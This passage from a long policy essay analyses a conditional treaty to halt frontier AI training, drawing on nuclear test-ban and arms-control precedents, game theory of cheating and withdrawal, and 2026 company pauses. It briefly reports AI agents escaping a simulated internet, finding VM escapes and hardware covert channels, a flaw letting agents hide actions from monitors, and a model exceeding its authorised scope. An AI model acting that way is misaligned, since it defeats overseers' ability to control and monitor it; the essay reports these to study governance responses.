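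By late 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, most recently Tonga in July. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia is the ninth. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November that another state was close to ratifying, but he didn't name it. Its ratification will bring the treaty closer to entering into force only if it is one of the nine.

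The treaty has still achieved a good deal. In November 1996 the signatories set up a commission to prepare for its entry into force, and work on a global monitoring network began the next year. The network detects ground tremors, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and finished the last one in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification. Russia still runs them and sends the data to Vienna, where all signatories can use it.

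The network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. This weakens the senators' argument about undetected cheating but doesn't eliminate it, because the treaty also bans explosions too small for the network to detect. Finding those requires inspections on the ground, which can't begin until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Meanwhile, the United States accused China of testing in secret and China denied it, but nobody had the right to carry out an inspection to check.

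Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. The treaty doesn't fully explain this decline, because the United States and Russia had stopped testing before it opened for signature and had already learned a great deal from their earlier tests. The restraint is also fragile. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary quickly denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and there had been none by late September 2026.

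### What an AI treaty could copy

An AI treaty should have a much shorter list of required states. But a shorter list would not have rescued the test ban as a limit on the biggest powers, since the United States, China and Russia are all among the missing nine. An AI treaty can't leave out the first two either. The list could be limited to them, and the preparation could start without waiting for either to ratify:

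> This treaty enters into force 30 days after the United States, China and any three other states have ratified it. From the day they sign, signatories shall fund a commission to develop the joint tests and the chip register, and shall provisionally apply the inspection articles.

On-site access matters more for AI than it did for nuclear testing. A station in one country can record an explosion in another, so the monitoring network could grow even though the treaty was not in force. Training a model produces no seismic signal that foreign instruments can detect, so confirming a halt requires on-site access, which the test-ban organisation still lacks. A commission that only developed tests and trained inspectors would be useful, but it couldn't tell the parties whether a rival was ready to stop.

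The American government would also need legal authority to admit inspectors before the Senate had voted. Companies might let inspectors in voluntarily, as they already do when they submit models for testing. If they didn't, Congress would have to pass an inspection law for a treaty it hadn't yet approved. Legislators willing to pass that law would probably approve the treaty too, so provisional application may help least in the United States, where it is most needed.

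## Withdrawal and reneging once the halt is due

Suppose the treaty is in force, every party has a shutdown law, and the institutes find that loss of control is near. Their evidence will probably come from the most advanced models. The halt therefore falls due just when the state or company that owns those models believes it is closest to a decisive gain, so it has far more reason to keep training than it did when the treaty was signed.

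A state that wants to keep training can do so in four ways:

| Way out | What the state does | What the others can see | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful withdrawal | Gives notice under the exit clause and trains once the notice has run | Everything, months ahead | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Open breach | Keeps training and doesn't hide it | Everything, at once | Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, although that treaty had no suspension clause |
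| Secret breach | Announces a halt and trains at a hidden site | Nothing, until inspectors or defectors reveal it | The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban |
| Contesting the finding | Denies that the condition holds, so that no halt is due | The training, but not who is right | Russia and China rejected the Iran snapback |

Contesting the finding is probably the most tempting option. A state that does this stays in the treaty, keeps its right to inspect the others, and may be sincere. Arden put the danger at 5% when it signed, so it can see the same alarm as Belmar and honestly conclude that the risk is too low to justify stopping. The treaty's deciding authority rules on such disputes, but it can't make a government believe the ruling.

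### The gain from cheating

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Every year, each of two states chooses to halt or train. If both halt, each gets a reward *R*. If only one trains, it gets a larger reward, *T*, and the state that halted does worst of all. If both train, each gets *P*, which is less than *R*. Once either state cheats, they no longer trust each other, and both train every year from then on.

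Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year. Halting every year is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth *T* this year and *P* every year afterwards, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Halting is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a state needs a δ of at least 2/4, or 0.50, to keep the agreement. If a breakthrough seems near and *T* rises to 12, it needs at least 9/11, or 0.82. A state with a δ of 0.7 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second, although the penalty for cheating is the same in both.

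A breakthrough can also lower δ, because a state that expects the contest to end soon gives less weight to the future. Suppose Arden would normally give next year a weight of 0.9 but sees only an 80% chance that the contest will still be open by then. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is high enough when *T* is 5 but too low when *T* is 12.

The formula assumes the other state can still retaliate. If cheating gave Arden a permanent lead worth at least *R* a year, no value of δ would make halting worthwhile, since Arden would gain this year and lose nothing later. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last or be worth that much, so Arden's decision will depend on what it believes about this.

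### Why acceptance of the finding matters more than penalties

The reply to this gloomy result is that a government which believes the finding has less to gain from cheating. Let *p* be the probability it gives to losing control of its own AI if it keeps training, and *L* what it would then lose. The gain from cheating falls from *T* to *T* − *pL*. With *T* = 12 and *L* = 100, the bar changes as follows:

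| Probability the state gives to losing control | Gain from cheating | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 7 | 0.67 |
| 7% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 3 | 0 |

At 9%, cheating brings no more than joint restraint does. The table keeps *P* at 1, even though each state also faces the danger if both train. Lowering *P* by the same amount reduces the bar further, to 0.18 when the probability is 7%.

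A penalty also lowers the gain from cheating, but only if the other parties can detect the cheating and impose the penalty. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be 18 to cancel the extra gain of 9. The other parties might also have to impose it on the world's most powerful state. A government that believes in the danger is deterred by it even without monitoring.

A treaty may therefore gain more from involving the leading state's own scientists in the tests than from harsher sanctions. This is in tension with the earlier idea of denying the home institute a vote, which makes the finding less biased but easier for that institute's government to dismiss. Even without a vote, the home institute could take part in every test and publish its own interpretation of the results.

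Even states that believe in the danger may not halt. At a probability of 10%, cheating is worth 2, so each state prefers to halt if the other does. But if halting alone is worth 0 and mutual training 1, a state will halt only if it thinks the chance that the other will too is at least 50%. Inspections can provide that confidence, but they help much less when a state would rather cheat even if the other halts.

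A leader must also believe that the state's own training is dangerous. He can think AI is very dangerous when others build it but fairly safe when his own country does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. A head of government who reasoned this way could fully accept an alarming report and still continue training.

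### Why states insist on exits, and how they have used them

Most governments won't sign a major security treaty without a way out. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), compares an exit clause to insurance against a bad bargain. With that protection, more states join and they may accept heavier duties. The clause also makes it easier to leave when those duties become burdensome, and a state that can credibly threaten to leave gains bargaining power over the other members. Helfer counted roughly 1,500 exits between 1945 and 2004, from more than 5,000 multilateral treaties. Koremenos treats exit rules, like end dates, as a way for states to handle uncertainty about what an agreement will bring them.

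A sceptical government will sign a conditional treaty more readily if it can withdraw before a halt hurts it. But that is the worst time for it to leave, because the other parties are signing precisely to keep it in the treaty then.

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. If negotiators copied this wording into an AI treaty, the institutes' finding of loss-of-control risk would be an extraordinary event, giving the leading state a reason to leave.

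North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice that June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003, after removing the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras and expelling its inspectors, North Korea revived the old notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Other governments argued that it had to give a new three months' notice, and the parties have never formally settled its status. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Still, North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which has about 190 parties, so a loose exit clause doesn't necessarily lead to many exits.

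The United States withdrew lawfully, and with few repercussions, from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and construction of interceptor silos in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake and declared itself no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty, which had never entered into force.

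The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly breaching the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

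According to Scientific American, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, it cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The INF Treaty, one such agreement, is a good precedent for inspections between rivals but a less reassuring one for a lasting halt. One side apparently cheated while the treaty was in force, and the other had a banned type of missile ready to fly soon after leaving.

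New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended without either country withdrawing. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. The parties had already used the only extension available, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An AI treaty with an end date could also expire during a halt, unless the halt has its own release condition.

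### What the Vienna Convention allows

Negotiators are largely free to write stricter exit rules because Articles 54 to 62 of the Vienna Convention mostly defer to a treaty's own terms. These articles also limit the excuses a state can use to escape a halt.

| Article | General rule | Consequence for a conditional AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all parties consent | The parties may require long notice or forbid exit during a halt |
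| 55 | A treaty doesn't end merely because too few parties remain for it to have entered into force | If the United States left, China would stay bound unless the text released it |
| 56 | If the text has no exit clause, a state can't leave unless the parties intended a right to exit or the treaty's nature implies one; it then owes 12 months' notice | Saying nothing about exit makes leaving harder, but invites a dispute |
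| 57 and 58 | Parties may suspend a treaty as it provides or by consent; some may do so between themselves within limits | The text may include an agreed suspension rule |
| 59 | A later treaty between the same parties may replace an earlier one | The parties can replace the halt with a new regime |
| 60 | A serious breach can justify suspension or termination by the others | Reciprocal suspension is lawful in some cases even if the text doesn't mention it |
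| 61 | A state may leave if something indispensable to the treaty is permanently lost | Lost revenue or a lost lead in AI is no excuse |
| 62 | An unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances is an excuse only in rare cases | A finding of danger hardly qualifies, because the treaty exists to deal with one |

Under Article 55, if the leading state lawfully withdrew and resumed training, the other states would still have to keep theirs halted. They could suspend their halt under Article 60 only if the leader had breached the treaty, and lawful withdrawal is not a breach. The treaty should therefore specify the remaining states' obligations if either the United States or China leaves.

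In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would require the consent of every other party, and North Korea later went back to submitting reports. But it gave up little by staying, because the covenant's main sanction is criticism. A state that thought it could gain a decisive lead in AI would have a much stronger reason to ignore the legal presumption against withdrawal.

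### Longer notice and a locked exit

A notice period gives the other states time to respond to a withdrawal. Suppose Belmar needs six months to recall its staff, restore its training copies and start again. If Arden can leave on three months' notice, it can train alone for the three months before Belmar is ready. At a four-month doubling time, its AI would advance about 1.7-fold over those months. With a year's notice, Belmar could be ready on the day Arden leaves, which would remove much of Arden's gain from leaving.

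The notice period therefore has to be longer than the time needed to resume training. But it also gives the withdrawing state time to prepare, as the American missile test after the INF Treaty showed, and both sides might spend the year getting ready to race. The treaty should forbid preparations such as unsealing partly trained models until the notice period ends. A long notice period also does not constrain a state that is willing to resume training while still in the treaty.

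Negotiators could go further and lock the exit once a halt begins:

> A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. If the institutes make a finding before the notice expires, the withdrawal takes effect only when the halt ends.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are a good precedent, because many of their duties also apply only once a war begins. A state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until peace. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar clause, which kept Ukraine from effectively withdrawing while it was fighting Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other parties objected that the treaty didn't allow suspension, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply.

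Barring withdrawal after a finding could also cause something like a bank run. If test results worsen over several months, Arden may give notice before the institutes reach a finding and lock it in. The one-year notice period reduces this problem, because Arden would have to give notice more than a year before the finding to leave in time. Its notice would also warn the other parties that it doesn't intend to halt training.

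By Helfer's logic, fewer states might sign a treaty with the lock, because it takes away their insurance when they would value it most. States might accept a lock that expires after two years unless the institutes renew the finding. Those with leading companies would still dislike it, but it would at least address the fear that a temporary halt will last as long as the closure of the pollock fishery.

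### Suspending the halt in return

If a state seriously breaches the treaty, Article 60 lets the other parties act together by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. Any other party can suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and an AI halt would very likely qualify if a leading state ignored it. Article 65 requires three months' notice of such a suspension, except in cases of "special urgency".

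In the model, mutual training lowers the cheater's payoff by only *R* − *P* = 2 a year, while cheating with *T* = 12 raises it by 9 at once. So four years of retaliation couldn't deter even a state that cares about future years as much as the present one, and five would barely be enough.

Arden may doubt a threat of suspension if Belmar believes the finding, because resuming training in retaliation would endanger Belmar too. If neither believes the finding, the threat is credible but the halt seems pointless to both. A better punishment would hurt Arden without adding to the danger. For example, the others could stop selling Arden chips, or the Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying it with chip-making machines and servicing the ones it has. Arden could still use the chips it already had.

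A state that wants to resume training can also claim that its rival broke the treaty first. Before the INF Treaty ended, each side accused the other of violating it, with Russia claiming that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. An AI treaty could require the institutes or inspectors to confirm a breach before any state suspends the halt, and set a deadline for their decision.

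OpenAI adopted a company version of reciprocal suspension in April 2025. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports that the company said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These limits would be sensible in a treaty too, except that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

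### Putting the chips out of reach

Joint control of chips would limit what a state can do, whereas the remedies so far try to change what it wants to do. Arden, Belmar and Corin might extend offline licensing to every large data centre, with monthly licences that at least two of the three governments must approve. Arden could still withdraw or contest the finding, but if the other two refused to approve new licences, its known chips would stop within a month unless it could break the lock.

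Articles 54 to 62 don't forbid this, since states may consent to foreign control over equipment on their territory. The treaty would have to extend the arrangement through the notice period and any locked halt. In practice, however, Arden's police could enter the data centres and remove the inspectors. North Korea did much the same at its reactor site in December 2002. Expiring licences are more robust than seals, because seizing the building doesn't renew them.

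Seizure would also be visible, so a state could not use it to breach the treaty in secret. But the system would not stop a state from using hidden chips, and every party would have to trust that two others couldn't combine to shut down its industry without a finding. The United States makes or controls much of the relevant technology and would give up the most by sharing the keys. It has not accepted anything close to this. Of the four remedies, joint control would probably bind a leading state most effectively, but getting that state to agree to it would be hardest.

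### The promise Anthropic changed

No state has faced a treaty duty to halt frontier training, so the closest evidence is how AI companies have handled their own conditional pledges. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, removed that commitment.

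PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both statements express the fear of halting alone, which is the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The company used this argument to excuse dropping its pledge, but the same argument also supports a treaty.

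Anthropic rewrote its promise before July's incidents could test it, so it did not break the promise. It had done something similar before. In 2023 the company committed to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which set safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, its policy described the capabilities that would require the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

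A treaty would make this kind of reneging harder, since one party normally can't amend it alone. A government could still press for a weaker trigger and threaten to leave if the others refused.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI promises to respond to any "unacceptable safety risk", including by slowing or stopping development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. This pledge was in place when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it acted on it afterward. Anthropic also paused some work, though it no longer had its old pledge.

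| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold in mid-August | Smaller runs and tests were supposed to provide evidence first |
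| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Stricter isolation and a classifier that blocks suspicious actions |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Repairs after AI agents searched for ways out |
| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
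| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic has yet to resume |

The August pauses were partial. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says OpenAI had not paused all research, training or customer products. The company did stop research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by 19 August some Astra training met the new standards, while many other workloads were still waiting for safer environments. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold.

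One of the new rules is a small conditional halt. The monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a possible violation. Help Net Security reports that, for serious security alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff are therefore expected to stop when in doubt, whereas most capability triggers let work continue in that case. But the rule stops only that activity, so it is much easier to obey than a halt to frontier training.

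Anthropic ended its pause in stages. It had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August but kept some higher-risk environments off until staff reviewed them or updated the classifier, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). The classifier blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and notifies a person. External cyber tests also resumed under new practices.

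OpenAI's September pause came closest to a real halt of frontier training. After a model escaped its simulated internet through a configuration error, the company had teams of agents attack the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and a way to communicate through hardware. OpenAI fixed these faults and resumed on 1 October because the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while evading its monitors, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026).

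OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under a treaty, other parties would want that verification before training resumed.

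During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company now uses these safety cases to decide whether such training can proceed, though it calls fully rigorous ones an aspiration. Its condition for restoring live internet access during frontier training is vaguer. Access will stay off until better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

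GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites holding the model back as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. This was a real commercial sacrifice but a short one, since customers had the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the shelving became public.

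### A delay that nobody outside could check

No incident prompted Anthropic's latest pause. Amodei said the company needed time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to work such as alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained one to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

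Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm such dates.

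The prospectus also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

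### How far the company evidence goes

In 2026 two fierce competitors stopped valuable work without a law requiring it and, in OpenAI's case, without knowing whether others were being as careful. These pauses count against the most pessimistic view, that nobody will ever stop while rivals continue. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is also pessimistic, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure from Airbus.

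But the companies paused for only weeks. At a four-month doubling time, a rival that kept training would advance about 6% during an 11-day pause and 27% in six weeks, compared with eightfold in a year. In the model's terms, the companies showed that they would stop when *T* was fairly small. Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of how a company acts when it considers a longer halt while its rivals keep training.

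OpenAI also stopped for its own reasons, after an embarrassing incident that left it with identifiable faults to fix in its network and a reputation to protect. A treaty halt might instead rest on a disputed test of a competitor's model, with no repair that would clearly allow training to resume. OpenAI's decision therefore doesn't show that a company would stop because a foreign institute was worried.

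Newer proposals leave the same gaps. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he names no test that would change his mind. OpenAI proposed in November that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards before crossing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes such statements as a way to please different audiences while carrying on as usual. This criticism is too harsh on companies that did stop some training, but it is fair about pledges that let the companies making them decide whether a halt is due.

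Anthropic's delay will be a small test of this in January 2027. If a rival announces a large advance before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough while its lead is shrinking.

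## The case for halting now and the case against any halt

Campaigners for an immediate halt think a conditional treaty would stop training too late. The Trump administration and its allies oppose slowing AI at all, so they would presumably oppose a treaty that might require a halt.

### A draft treaty that starts with a ban

The most detailed plan for halting now comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty with these limits:

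| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| A run below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier draft clauses. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The draft also bans research that moves AI towards superintelligence, with exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

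Each state would have 120 days to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The United States and China would run the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. The ban might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research has a long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence.

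The draft also contains a conditional halt. If a permitted run shows worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. A treaty can therefore ban the largest runs and also set a trigger for smaller ones. But since either of the two powers could veto the pause, this trigger would be easier to block than one that uses reversed voting.

A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, the parties could sabotage or bomb data centres, even in countries that never signed. This might stop a small country, but attacking the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The draft therefore depends on those two powers wanting the ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead.

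### Nobody knows how close the danger is

The first argument for halting now is that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Some campaigners also expect very little warning. At a London march in November 2026, one protester said superintelligence might be only a year or two away, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

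A supporter of the conditional treaty can reply that a low enough trigger leaves a margin for error, but the margin doesn't help much if a model's capabilities jump past it or the model hides what it can do.

The same ignorance affects the ban. Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses, and lifting the ban would require strong evidence of safety, which is harder to get than evidence of danger. They answer that a ban that lasts too long is a less serious mistake than a training run that goes too far, because governments can end the ban but may have no way to recover from the run.

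A simple model shows how good the trigger has to be. Suppose a halt costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. An immediate halt is worth *pL* − *C*. If a conditional treaty misses a share *m* of real dangers and never raises a false alarm, it is worth *p*(1 − *m*)(*L* − *C*). Halting now is better when

*m* > *C*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(*L* − *C*)].

The table gives the largest share of dangers the trigger can miss before an immediate halt becomes the better choice. "No limit" means that the drawbacks of an immediate halt outweigh its benefits.

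| Probability that the danger is real | Loss 5 times the cost of a halt | Loss 100 times the cost | Loss 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | No limit | 9.9% |
| 10% | No limit | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At that probability, with a loss 100 times the cost, the test in the earlier examples falls just short of justifying waiting, because it misses 10% of dangerous models. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty would need a trigger far better than any existing test, so they can consistently reject the conditional treaty in favour of a ban.

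But the table assumes that governments would accept either treaty. If the chance of danger is 10%, the loss would be 100 times the cost of a halt, and the trigger misses 30% of dangers, the conditional treaty is worth 77% as much as the ban. It is then the better goal if governments are less than 77% as likely to accept the ban as they are to accept the conditional treaty. By Scher and colleagues' own account, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to halt AI development.

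Pause campaigners are trying to change this. On 14 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris called for a treaty, according to TVN's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. PauseAI's French branch wants a binding treaty that pauses the most advanced AI until its safety can be guaranteed, according to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. Crowds this small don't show that a ban is feasible. But no government has signed a conditional treaty either, so the idea that one would be more feasible is still a guess.

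### Halting gets harder with time

The second argument is that a later halt would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in four years a training run just above 10²² FLOP could do what takes 10²⁴ today, and inspectors would have to find clusters about an eightieth of the size. A single invention can also save years of work. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

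Chips will also spread in the meantime. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI centres probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they recognise what is at stake. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, inspectors also have to control who runs it, which is more invasive.

A conditional treaty can require chip registration and inspections from the first day, so the spread of chips doesn't by itself justify halting now. Algorithmic progress is a stronger argument for halting now, because the treaty would let research continue until the halt was triggered. If research continued for four years before a finding of loss-of-control risk, inspectors would have to detect much smaller training runs once the halt began.

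On the other hand, a halt may become politically easier as it becomes technically harder. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. They probably would not all have supported a slowdown before that summer's incidents. More evidence might persuade governments too, if it comes in time.

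MIRI's plan also begins with steps short of a halt. Scher and colleagues describe one possible staged route, which starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, research on verification, and chip tracking. Later, the two countries would notify each other before large training runs. Supporters of a conditional treaty want nearly all of these measures too, so the two camps could work together for years before they had to choose between a ban and a conditional halt.

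### Racing to the brink

When Barten's essay appeared online, one reader raised the third argument for halting now by asking whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there".

One objection to a conditional treaty is that it gives developers permission to keep going. This is only partly fair, because developers don't need permission today, and the treaty would add a limit where there is none. But a company could tell a worried parliament that its training complies with an international safety treaty, and legislators might then drop stricter rules.

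The other part is that the treaty could speed up the race. A company that expects a halt in 2029 has a reason to finish its biggest run in 2028, especially if it may keep selling the finished model while its rivals can't train a better one. Taking the model that triggered the halt offline would reduce this incentive, but only for that model. A speed limit would do more:

> Until the authority makes a finding, no party may allow a training run that uses more than twice the computation of the largest run declared in the previous year.

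If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the effective size of the largest run could still grow sixfold a year. But a developer couldn't get far ahead through computation alone, and the institutes could test models of intermediate size. However, the clause imposes an active duty, which would make the treaty harder for sceptics to sign, and it couldn't prevent a jump that came from a new algorithm.

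### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced many people to the risks of superintelligence, now argues that a pause should probably come late and be short. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

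In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This compares launching now only with never launching. His next model allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying. The best delay is

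*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, *m*₀ and *m*₁, are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
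| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
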